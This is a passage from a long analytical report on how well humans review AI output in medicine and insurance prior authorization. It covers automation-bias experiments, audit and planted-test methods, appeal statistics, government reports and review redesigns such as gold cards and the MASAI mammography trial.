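Checking a drafted message is closer to what an insurance reviewer does with a prepared denial, because the easiest course is to send it. Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory tested this in a 2025 simulation, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. They asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained serious errors:

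- a misspelled drug name;
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines;
- a failure to recognize signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and only one physician caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. So for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the physicians edited it but left the error in. An employer that counted edits as evidence of careful review would have been wrong about these physicians. Ninety percent of the physicians said they trusted the tool, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

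The simulation may exaggerate the risk, since no real patient would suffer from a mistake. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports face-matching experiments, notes that people may agree with an AI more readily when wrong decisions have no consequences.

Real clinicians also ignore most drafts. At a large New York health system, 75 staff used 19.4% of the drafts they received between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians used few drafts in practice and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. Ignoring a draft is much safer than ignoring a sepsis alert, because the clinician can write a better reply.

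These findings don't show how many errors clinicians miss in the drafts they choose to send, but AI drafts do contain errors. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. AI drafts often contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and often left out follow-up questions that a doctor would have asked.

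Missing questions are particularly hard for a reviewer to catch. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, points out that an omission is harder to notice than a mistake because nothing on the page looks wrong. It also gives some of the best evidence for human checking, which reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition mistakes often produce an odd word or a nonsensical sentence, and people who find errors in most notes have good reason to keep looking.

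### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Wrong advice was common in these experiments. Twelve of the last 40 mammography suggestions were wrong, as were 4 of the 18 drafted messages and about one in eight of CORA's answers. Wrong advice may be much rarer in routine use, in which case reviewers will probably miss a larger share of it.

One reason is that the same warning sign is weaker evidence of a fault when errors are rare. Suppose that 80% of faulty drafts contain an odd detail, and so do 10% of sound ones. If 20% of all drafts are faulty, a draft with the detail has a 67% chance of being faulty. If only 1% are faulty, the chance is 7.5%. A reviewer who investigates whenever the chance exceeds 10% will investigate the draft in the first case but not in the second. This isn't necessarily careless, because at a 1% error rate the reviewer would have to investigate about 13 such drafts to find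 one that is faulty.

Attention probably declines as well. A nurse who reads 50 drafts a day at that error rate will see a faulty one every other day and get little practice recognizing them. The researchers who ran the message simulation suspected that a long run of good drafts had made the physicians less vigilant. Better software may also eliminate the obvious mistakes first, leaving those that are harder to see.

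The size of this effect in medicine is uncertain because these experiments did not compare clinicians who saw frequent errors with clinicians who saw rare ones. But patients may have better results even if the catch rate falls a lot. Suppose a clinic sends 10,000 drafted replies and is considering two replacements for its software. The rates in this table are invented.

| | Current software | Slightly better software | Much better software |
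|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| Errors | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 600 | 320 | 60 |
| Errors sent to patients | 400 | 480 | 140 |

With the much better software, reviewers catch half as large a share of the errors, yet patients receive about a third as many. The slightly better software makes things worse, because the reviewers relax more than the software improves. By Naito's formula for missed errors, a change from error rate p₁ and catch rate d₁ to p₂ and d₂ helps patients when

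p₂(1 − d₂) < p₁(1 − d₁).

With the current software, 4% of replies go out with an error. Any software with an error rate below 4% would therefore be an improvement even if reviewers caught none of its errors.

Reviewers also spend more time on each error they catch when the software is better. Reading all 10,000 drafts at two minutes each takes 333 hours, which is 33 minutes per error caught with the current software and about five and a half hours with the much better software. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much harm each remaining error would do.

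For the same reason, a low overall rate of harm doesn't show that reviewers are good at catching errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomized trial of software that helps pathologists diagnose lung disease, pathologists adopted a wrong suggestion to the patient's detriment in only 0.2% of all observations. That rate is reassuring about the software and the pathologists together, but it includes the observations in which the software was right and there was nothing to catch. By a similar measure, physicians lost a right answer because of wrong advice from CORA in only about 2% of decisions, although they caught just a third of its errors.

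### When the AI does better alone

If clinicians often miss a machine's errors and sometimes reject its correct advice, the machine may do better without them. Several trials suggest this. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 helped physicians diagnose written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to the model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group.

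The physicians could consult the model as they liked and did not have to approve or reject a finished answer, so this was not quite a test of human review. The result suggests that they made poor use of good advice, but it is weaker evidence on whether they would have caught bad advice.

*AI Consilium* summarizes two later trials. In one, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than physicians without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform the model alone. In the other, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but again the combination was not clearly better than the AI alone. These results fit Grove and colleagues' older finding that formulas tend to predict at least as well as experts.

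In the CORA experiment, physicians' review made the final answers less accurate than CORA's own, though it could have made them more accurate. A physician who copied every answer from CORA would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians achieved with its help. One who always knew whether to trust CORA or their own first answer would have scored 94%. The physicians often relied on their own judgment when they should have trusted CORA. They adopted its answer in only 64% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right.

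Clinicians can be even worse at choosing when to disagree. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* collected 1,300 assessments of ear images. With the software, clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses but changed 46 right ones to wrong ones. When they first disagreed with the software, they were right 96% of the time if they then accepted its answer and 32% of the time if they rejected it. Professors rejected its answer about twice as often as senior trainees did, but were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections.

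These figures depend on the software being much more accurate than the people, which limits how far an insurer could use them to argue for discouraging overrides. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the AI also improved estimates on average. But on the important question of whether tumor cells made up more than 25% of a sample, it led the experts to correct 29 wrong judgments and abandon 38 right ones. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

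Written test cases also favor the machine, because someone has already collected the relevant facts and put them into words, and the case has a known answer. A doctor who examines the patient may find something that isn't in the record, which an insurer's reviewer could learn only by asking that doctor. Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes the machine makes, and a person who catches only a third of them may still be worth having if those include the dangerous ones.

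The models in these trials are older than the leading models of late 2026. Goh and colleagues used GPT-4, Cusacovich and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Chanda and colleagues used Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers. A more recent trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians who had been trained in AI advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Physicians who also saw ratings of the advice's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much the errors lowered physicians' scores. But it suggests that even with training and a newer model, physicians didn't check the advice as well as they could have.

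Experiments with planted errors mainly test the reviewers, so their results should stay relevant as models improve, but comparisons between clinicians and AI will become outdated sooner. On a larger set of the same kind of skin questions, Chanda and colleagues' system was wrong 7% of the time when it used GPT-5. The physicians who checked Llama-4 Scout's answers failed to catch errors in about 8% of their decisions. At those rates, unreviewed answers from GPT-5 would contain slightly fewer model errors than Llama-4 Scout's answers did after physicians had checked them.

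## How to tell whether review is real

Researchers who plant wrong advice know the right answer to every case, so they can count the errors that reviewers miss. An insurer usually doesn't have those answers. Its records show who signed each denial, how long each review took and how often reviewers disagreed with the software, but not how many denials were wrong. To find that out, someone has to re-examine the cases, including those that no patient appealed.

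### An audit of 10,000 denials

Suppose an insurer's software recommends 10,000 denials in a month. Reviewers overturn 100 and sign the other 9,900. Outside doctors then read all 10,000 files and conclude that 800 of the recommendations, or 8%, were wrong. The reviewers had overturned only 50 of those 800, along with 50 recommendations that were right.

The reviewers caught 50 of 800 errors, or about 6%. The other 750 patients received wrong denials, and the insurer paid for 50 treatments it could properly have refused. The signature record looks perfect because a qualified person decided every case. The 1% override rate could mean that the software is very good.

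The override rate alone can't distinguish this team from much better or worse ones, because all of them could have the same 1% rate. Reviewers who overturned 100 cases at random would catch about eight errors, or 1% of all errors, while reviewers who made only correct overrides would catch 100, or 12.5%.

The override rate is more informative when the insurer knows how often the software is wrong. If 8% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers overturn 1%, they are catching at most an eighth of the errors. If only 0.5% are wrong, reviewers who overturn 1% could be catching every error.

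Managers may also treat overrides as waste. In January 2022, a CVS employee proposed a goal for how often requests went to doctors. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the employee's boss wanted to reduce only "unnecessary" referrals, but implied that success would be measured by the doctors' denial rates. By that measure, a referral looks unnecessary if the doctor approves the request, even if a nurse was about to refuse it by mistake.

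An audit doesn't have to cover every file. The outside doctors could read all 100 overrides and a random sample of 400 signed denials, which would take 250 hours at half an hour per file. They would expect to find about 30 wrong denials in the sample. Allowing for chance, that would put the catch rate between about 5% and 9%, which is precise enough to show that the reviewers miss more than nine errors in ten.

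### Time per case

Review time is the easiest measure to collect, and a very short time can rule out a careful review. Nobody can read a patient's record in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged on PxDx claims. A long time is much weaker evidence that a review was careful, because the reviewer may have opened the file and then answered the phone.

Averages also hide how reviewers divide their time. A doctor who spends 20 minutes on each of ten cases and five seconds on each of 90 others averages about two minutes. A more useful measure is whether review time varies with the material. If a reviewer spends 40 seconds each on a three-page file and a 90-page file, they probably aren't reading the longer one. An insurer could check this from its existing logs, although reviewers who knew about the check could defeat it by leaving long files open.

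### Planted test cases

An insurer can also measure the catch rate by mixing test files into the reviewers' normal work. Each test file would contain a recommended denial that specialists had already judged wrong. If reviewers corrected 6 of 100 test files, their true catch rate on such files would probably lie between about 3% and 12%. The MedStar simulation with faulty drafts used the same idea.

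The result depends heavily on which errors the insurer plants. Most reviewers will notice a request for a knee scan attached to a record about a shoulder, but fewer will find the one sentence on page 60 that shows the patient meets the coverage rule. An insurer could get a good score by planting easy errors. A fairer test would reuse real denials that an audit had found to be wrong, with the names and dates changed.

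Test files should be rare, since reviewers may look harder if they expect many errors. If 1% of files are tests, a team of 20 reviewers who each handle 80 files a day will see 100 tests in just over six working days. The insurer would also need to check how often reviewers overturn correct denials, because a reviewer who overturned every denial would catch every planted error.

### The inspector general's 2022 re-review

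*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG), shows what an independent re-review involves. The office drew a random sample from all the denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. The sample included 247 eligible prior authorization denials. Medical billing experts checked each one against Medicare's coverage rules, and physicians read the records when the question was medical.

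The office counted a service as medically necessary only if a panel of three physicians agreed, but one physician could confirm that it was unnecessary. Although this procedure favored the insurers, an estimated 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules (confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%).

Closer reading would have prevented some of these denials. One insurer refused Botox for a patient with incontinence because it lacked information about earlier use of the drug, although the request had included those records. Other denials followed from the insurers' criteria. An insurer denied a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because it had supplied a cane within the past five years. Medicare had no such limit, and the physicians found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane.

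A reviewer could have read the whole walker file and still refused the request under the insurer's criteria. The 13% therefore includes wrong denials from all causes, not only careless reading. The rate may also have changed since CMS restricted insurers' use of their own criteria in 2024.

The office sampled only requests that the insurers had refused, so the 13% doesn't show what share of wrong denials the reviewers caught. Suppose 130 of 1,000 signed denials are wrong. The reviewers caught 7% of the errors if they had stopped ten other wrong denials, and 80% if they had stopped 520. To calculate that share, an auditor needs the recommendations that reviewers overturned as well as the denials they signed.

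The office also examined refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. An estimated 18% of the refused requests met both Medicare's rules and the insurers' own billing rules, and were refused mostly because of staff mistakes and badly programmed systems. One insurer's software picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider, which made the provider seem to be outside its network. The insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests. An audit that finds one such error can lead to the correction of many others.

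CMS does not produce a comparable rate. Its annual audits check a sample of each audited insurer's denials but do not calculate what share were inappropriate, according to HHS OIG.

### When the auditors disagree

The value of a re-review depends on the second reviewers' judgment. HHS OIG's *Unclear Medicare Requirements Led to Differing Interpretations of Inpatient Rehabilitation Facility Documentation* (2026) tested this with 200 claims that traditional Medicare had paid for stays in rehabilitation hospitals. A contractor's specialist physician decided that 158 failed Medicare's requirements. Industry groups reviewed those 158 and put the error rate in "the high teens to low twenties". They then picked 19 claims to defend, and CMS agreed with them on 14.

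The industry chose these 14 cases as its strongest, so they don't show how often the specialist was wrong overall. Many of the disputes also concerned paperwork, such as plans of care and records of weekly meetings. But all of these people drew very different conclusions from the same records. The office blamed unclear rules and made four recommendations, three of which CMS rejected.

Even rare mistakes by auditors can distort an audit. If the auditors in the 10,000-case example recognize 95% of the wrong recommendations but misjudge 5% of the correct ones, they will report 760 real errors and 460 false ones, so more than a third of the reported errors will be false. Requiring several doctors to agree, as the inspector general did in 2022, removes many of these mistakes but costs more. An insurer should also have some files read twice by people who don't know the earlier decision, and publish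 how often they agree.

### What an 80.7% success rate on appeal means

Appeals are the most widely quoted evidence about wrong denials. In 2024, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered, according to KFF. Because most denials were never appealed, the overturn rate doesn't establish that four in five of all denials are wrong.

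Insurers reversed about 380,000 of the 4.1 million denials on appeal, or about 9%, and upheld about 90,000. The other 3.6 million were never appealed, so the appeal figures don't show how many of those were wrong.

The patients who appeal are not a random sample, so the share of appeals that succeed doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong. Suppose 130 of an insurer's 1,000 denials are wrong. Of those 130 patients, 93 appeal, as do 22 patients whose denials were correct. If the insurer decides every appeal correctly, it will reverse 93 of the 115 appealed denials, or 81%, although only 13% of all its denials were wrong. The success rate could be just as high if far more denials were wrong and most of those patients didn't appeal.

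Some evidence suggests that many patients do give up. HHS OIG estimated that insurers reversed only about a fifth of the wrong denials in its 2019 study within three months, mostly after appeals. The insurers reversed every wrong denial in the sample that someone appealed, so the problem was evidently that few people appealed, at least in a sample of this size.

Reversals on appeal can overstate how often the first reviewer was wrong. Connole reported AHIP's argument that insurers often reverse a denial because the doctor's office has sent information that was missing before. In that case, the first reviewer may have judged the original file correctly.

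A rough comparison partly supports AHIP. In 2019, patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed at least 6% of denials. In the inspector general's study of that year, only 2.8% of all denials involved requests that had met the rules from the start and were reversed within three months. The two figures cover different periods and groups of insurers, and the smaller one has a wide margin of error. Still, the gap suggests that many successful appeals involved something other than a mistake about the original request.

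A denial attributed to missing documents can also be a failure of review. In the Botox case, the insurer already had the documents, and in other cases the inspector general's physicians thought the existing records were sufficient. An insurer could distinguish missing documents from failed review by having someone reread the original file after each successful appeal, without the new material, and record whether the request should have been approved the first time.

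A failed appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right. Cigna upheld its refusal to pay for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test on appeal, but an outside doctor later reversed it. The wording of a denial may also affect the appeal. In 2019, Humana changed the templates its reviewers used to explain decisions on care after hospital stays. A lead medical director wrote that the changes would improve the company's ability "to uphold a denial on appeal", according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

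### The 2026 reports on care after hospital stays

In June 2026, the HHS inspector general (OIG) published two reports on admissions to facilities where patients recover after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions. Both use June 2024 data from 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, about 86% of the Medicare Advantage total, according to PALTmed (2026).

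The reports rely on the insurers' decisions and appeal results, so, unlike the 2022 study, they don't estimate what share of all denials were wrong. The table combines their main results, as summarized in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), with the 2024 figures for all services. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Share of all denials reversed |
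|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The largest insurers had some of the highest denial rates. For long-term care hospitals, CVS denied 80% of requests, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%, according to MedCity News' *OIG* (2026). A high denial rate doesn't show that the denials were wrong, since doctors may request this expensive care too readily. But for rehabilitation hospitals, the share of appealed denials that were overturned ranged from 14% to 86%, depending on the insurer.

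The 95% for skilled nursing facilities is harder to explain. KFF suggests that insurers may reverse denials to avoid independent review, which is automatic when they uphold one. Losing that review lowers the plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score. An insurer might therefore pay for a stay it still considers unnecessary.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the same insurers faced the same outside review when they upheld most denials for the other two kinds of facility. Cost may account for some of the difference. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a skilled nursing stay in 2023, compared with $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital, so overturning a nursing denial costs an insurer less. The initial reviews of nursing requests may also have been worse.

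naviHealth's results point toward a problem with the initial reviews. It handled half of all the skilled nursing requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves. Insurers later overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth, naviHealth's owner, overturned 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

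Missing documents are a less convincing excuse here. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a naviHealth employee said at a January 2023 meeting that the company's online checklist made staff much less likely to have to ask for more information. If the checklist worked, most requests should have arrived fairly complete. However, about 15% of requests still came through UnitedHealthcare's older portal, and a complete checklist doesn't guarantee that the record contains every relevant fact.

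Even for patients who won their appeals, the initial denial delayed care by five to six days on average, often while the patient remained in a hospital bed. Some families presumably accept home care instead of waiting, and their denials then count as unappealed.

### Why insurers may tolerate wrong denials

Appeals give insurers little reason to review carefully the first time if few people appeal. At the 5% appeal rate that Cigna expected for PxDx, its 17,800 yearly denials of the nerve test would lead to about 890 appeals. Even if all of them succeeded, Cigna would give back only $120,000 of the $2.4 million it expected to save. If each appeal also cost $200 to handle, the total would be about $300,000, an eighth of the expected savings.

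An insurer that could predict appeals could reduce even this cost. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss using machine learning on naviHealth's cases. Notes from a follow-up meeting recorded a "high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" for care after hospital stays. The group wanted to identify which denials patients were likely to appeal and what caused the reversals. Its stated aim was "making the correct decision early in the process".

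Past appeals are a good place to look for mistakes. If appeals showed that reviewers kept overlooking therapy notes, UnitedHealthcare could tell them to check the notes in every case. But the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that the company might focus on cases likely to be appealed rather than on wrong denials in general.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 130 are wrong. Forty patients with wrong denials appeal and win, and ten with correct denials appeal and lose, so 80% of appeals succeed. If the insurer instead predicted exactly which 40 patients would win and approved their requests at the start, only the other ten would appeal, and all of them would lose. The success rate on appeal would fall from 80% to zero, although 90 patients would still have wrong denials.

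The emails record a discussion and don't establish that UnitedHealthcare built such a tool. In the 2024 data, its nursing denials were still almost always overturned on appeal, the opposite of what a successful tool would produce. CVS also made predicting how many appeals its denials would cause a "top priority" in 2020, but never used the model. Such a prediction can simply help an insurer decide how many people to hire.

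### If software writes the appeals

AI could make appeals much more common by drafting the letter and finding the relevant passages in the record. An appeal that once took a patient an evening may now take only a few minutes. The share of denials appealed barely changed between 2023 and 2024, though it had risen from 7.5% in 2019.

More appeals would add to the workload of the second human check. If patients appealed half of the 4.1 million denials, the number of appeals would rise from about 470,000 to just over two million. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 535 full-time doctors instead of about 120. If insurers kept the same 120, each appeal would get less than seven minutes.

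The success rate would also become harder to interpret. If 40% of the additional appeals succeeded, insurers would reverse about a million denials a year, a quarter of the total, instead of 380,000. But the overall success rate would fall from 81% to 49%, which insurers might present as proof that their denials had improved.

The insurers would uphold the other million or so, which would then go to the independent reviewer, about eleven times as many as in 2024. Unless the independent reviewer also expanded, this final human check could become as hurried as the initial one.

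More appeals would still benefit patients by exposing wrong denials that now go unchallenged and by making careless denials less profitable. An insurer that expected half its patients to appeal would have much more reason to get the decision right the first time. It might also use software to answer the appeals, and a doctor could then end up choosing between two machine-written arguments about a record that nobody had read.

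### What insurers now have to publish

A 2024 federal regulation requires many insurers to publish statistics on prior authorization each year. It covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and plans sold on the federally run insurance marketplace. According to KFF, insurers must list the services that need approval, excluding drugs, and report:

- the shares of standard and urgent requests they approved and denied;
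- the share of standard requests they approved after an appeal;
- the share they approved after extending the deadline;
- the average and median time to a decision.

The first reports, covering 2025, were due by March 31, 2026. KFF collected them from the largest insurers:

| | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned | Median time, standard requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | About 1 day |
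| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | About 1 day |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 43% | About 1 day |

The 67% and the 80.7% from 2024 aren't directly comparable, so the difference doesn't show that insurers have become less generous. The new figure covers only standard requests to six large insurers, and CMS says it should include outside reviews as well as the insurers' own. KFF also weighted the new data by membership, because insurers don't have to publish how many requests or appeals they received.

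An average denial rate can change considerably depending on whether insurers are weighted by members or by requests. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8%, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%. If the two had equal membership, their average denial rate would be 8.5% weighted by members but 6.4% weighted by requests. Both insurers issued about 13 denials per 100 members, so Elevance's rate may be lower simply because it requires approval for more routine care.

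Neither the denial rate nor the decision time measures how closely anyone reviewed a request. An insurer with a 5% denial rate may have read every file or none of them. A median decision time of one day includes time spent waiting, so a doctor could spend ten seconds on a request that sat in a queue for 23 hours. If software approves more than half of all requests, the median reflects the software's speed rather than the reviewers'.

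CMS is making the reports somewhat clearer. In its template for 2027, it asks insurers to show the numbers used to calculate their percentages, but doesn't require them to. A proposed rule would require those numbers, standardize the calculations and add the share of requests that remain denied after appeal, but it would not require separate figures for each type of service. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many decisions they made with technology such as AI. That would show how much the plans rely on software, but not how well people check it.

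The number of reviewers would be more revealing because, together with the number of cases, it would give a rough upper limit on the time available for each one. In 2026, two senators asked UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana how many employees and contractors evaluate requests for care after hospital stays, and how many of them are doctors. In their letter to Humana, which Senator Richard Blumenthal's office published in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, they also asked for yearly counts of requests, denials and appeals. The senators wanted answers by July 28.

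The HHS inspector general has asked CMS to collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor that handled each request. Its office lists the recommendation as open, with an update due on December 7, 2026. CMS has begun a voluntary pilot that uses more detailed data, and it plans to require such reporting for Medicare Advantage starting in 2027. Self-insured private employers don't have to publish any of this data.

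## Ways to redesign review and the evidence for them

If an insurer learns from an audit that its reviewers miss most wrong denials, it may achieve more by changing what they do than by spending the same money on more reviewers. The simplest change is to send reviewers fewer cases.

### Exempting doctors with good records

Under a "gold card" program, an insurer exempts doctors from prior authorization if it nearly always approved their past requests. Texas passed a gold card law in 2021, and at least nine other states have one, according to MDedge's *State-Mandated ‘Gold Card’ Programs to Ease Prior Authorization Burdens Offer Little Relief*. A Texas doctor qualifies for an exemption for a particular service by submitting at least five requests for it and getting 90% of them approved, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *FAQ on preauthorization exemptions*.

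After three years, only 3% of Texas providers had qualified for an exemption, according to AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), a review of the evidence. Doctors have to earn a separate exemption for each service from each insurer. The law also excludes Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and self-insured employers, so it covers about a fifth of the state's market.

The 90% rule is hard on doctors who make few requests. A doctor with five to nine requests needs every one approved, because a single denial in nine lowers the approval rate to 89%. If each request has a 92% chance of approval, the doctor has a 66% chance of qualifying with five requests, 47% with nine and 81% with ten.

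Texas amended the law in 2025 after complaints that the evaluation period was too short, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. Insurers now examine a year of requests instead of six months, and count requests from all their plans, including those the law doesn't cover. A doctor who is refused an exemption can ask an independent organization to re-examine the denials that led to the refusal, which makes it harder for an insurer to withhold exemptions by wrongly denying requests. Medicare's WISeR pilot goes further in Texas by exempting doctors who earn a gold card for all the pilot's services (West, 2026, *WISeR to Roll Out Gold-Card Program for Texas Physicians July 6*).

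Even a generous exemption program might not free much reviewer time. Suppose doctors with a 95% approval rate send an insurer 3,000 requests a month, and software already approves 2,600 of them at once. Exempting these doctors would spare reviewers only 400 cases, or about 27 hours a month at four minutes each. The insurer would also pay for 150 services it would have refused. In a survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), 39 requests took a practice 13 hours, or 20 minutes each. At that rate, the exemption would save the doctors' offices much more time, about 1,000 hours a month.

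Ravi Gupta, a physician at Johns Hopkins who studies prior authorization, told MDedge that doctors whose gold cards exempt them from it might become "more indiscriminate". He also worried that large medical groups have more staff to help them qualify. Occasional audits could address the first problem. Sun, Alpert and Jeon are studying a program in which continued exemption depends on audits, in *From Gatekeeping to Audits*. As of August 2026, no study had measured how gold cards affect spending or patients' health, according to AcademyHealth.

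### Dropping services from prior authorization

An insurer can also stop reviewing a service for everyone, which saves work for its own staff and doctors' offices. Most of the good evidence on how much unnecessary care it would then pay for comes from studies of adding a review requirement. AcademyHealth summarizes these studies.

Medicare required approval for repeated, scheduled ambulance rides, a service with a record of improper use. Spending on the rides fell by 77%, and researchers detected no harm to patients' health or access to care. In another study, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues examined low-income patients whom Medicare had randomly assigned to default drug plans. Patients whose plan restricted a drug were 26.8% less likely to fill a prescription for it. The restrictions saved about $96 per patient a year and cost about $10 in paperwork, excluding doctors' paperwork costs. But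 about half the patients diverted from a restricted drug took no drug at all, and nobody knows how many of them needed one.

Review can harm patients when it interrupts treatment. Kyle and Keating studied Medicare patients who were stable on cancer pills when their plan began requiring approval for the drug. Their next refill was delayed by about ten days on average, and their odds of stopping the drug within four months rose sevenfold.

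Fewer studies have examined removing an approval requirement, and their results conflict. One study found that prescriptions for buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction, rose after state Medicaid programs stopped requiring approval for it. A larger analysis of 23 states found no substantial overall change.

These results support keeping review for a few services with documented overuse and cheaper alternatives, and dropping it for much of the rest. Skin substitutes for wounds are probably one of the services to keep reviewing. Between 2019 and 2024, traditional Medicare's yearly spending on them grew roughly fortyfold, to over $10 billion. Medicare Advantage plans restricted them and spent about 93% less on similar patients, according to AcademyHealth. Insurers disagree about which other services to review. A study that Gupta worked on compared five Medicare Advantage insurers and found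 that the services all five would have reviewed made up only 12% of Medicare spending.

By their own count, insurers that signed the 2025 pledge cut prior authorizations by 11%, or 6.5 million, but doctors surveyed by the AMA that December still reported about 40 requests a week. Insurers may also move review to after treatment. Early analyses of hospital bills suggest that these later payment denials are rising as prior authorization falls. A later denial doesn't delay care, but it may leave the hospital or the patient with the bill.

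### Capping what enters review

Dropping a service lowers the workload once, and growth can then use up the time saved. Naito therefore proposes a permanent cap on the hours that reviewers spend on cases each week. Work they don't finish waits until the next week. If K is the weekly cap, A the hours of new work and Q the backlog, the next week's backlog is

Q′ = max(0, Q + A − K).

If review is capped at 100 hours a week and 120 hours of new work arrive each week, the backlog grows by 20 hours a week. The cap protects the time each case gets but doesn't prevent delay, so the institution must also limit incoming work.

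To do this without judging the merits of a submission, Naito gives each one a score based on things a computer can count, such as pages. The score is

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

where each x is a count divided by its usual value, and each w is a weight estimated from past review times. With weights of one, a file three times the usual length that cites twice the usual number of documents scores six. Submitters with high scores or many submissions must spend time on each extra one, for example by waiting. They can't pay a fee instead, since a fee large enough to deter a rich company would shut out everyone else.

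The evidence for this is theoretical. In Naito's simulations, the design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. That advantage disappeared in most simulations if submitters learned to get around the score within about six years. In a real attempt in 2007, the US patent office limited the number of claims in an application, but it withdrew the rule two years later after a court challenge.

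The design would work badly in insurance if it limited doctors' requests. The sickest patients have the longest records, so they would get the highest scores and wait longest. In the example, the backlog would reach a week's work after five weeks, and reviewers would start to miss the seven-day limit for standard requests.

Capping the number of requests an insurer can hold for review would make more sense. An insurer with 100 reviewer hours a week and 15-minute reviews could hold at most 400 requests a week and would have to approve the rest. It would then have a reason to hold the requests most likely to be unjustified, and to hire reviewers if it wanted to hold more. It would also approve some unnecessary care whenever it reached the cap. AcademyHealth's review of current reforms includes no such cap and no test of one.

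### The MASAI mammography trial

The best evidence that software can reduce reviewers' work without making them miss more comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

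Breast cancer screening programs can use AI to score mammograms, then have two radiologists read only those that score 10 and one radiologist read the rest. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this cut the reading workload by 44%. If one mammogram in ten scores 10, then 100 women need 110 readings instead of the 200 needed when every mammogram is read twice, which is 45% fewer. Radiologists using the software also found 29% more cancers, without more false alarms.

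The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer dangerous ones are missed. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round, and they tend to be more aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to one of the two methods.

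| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
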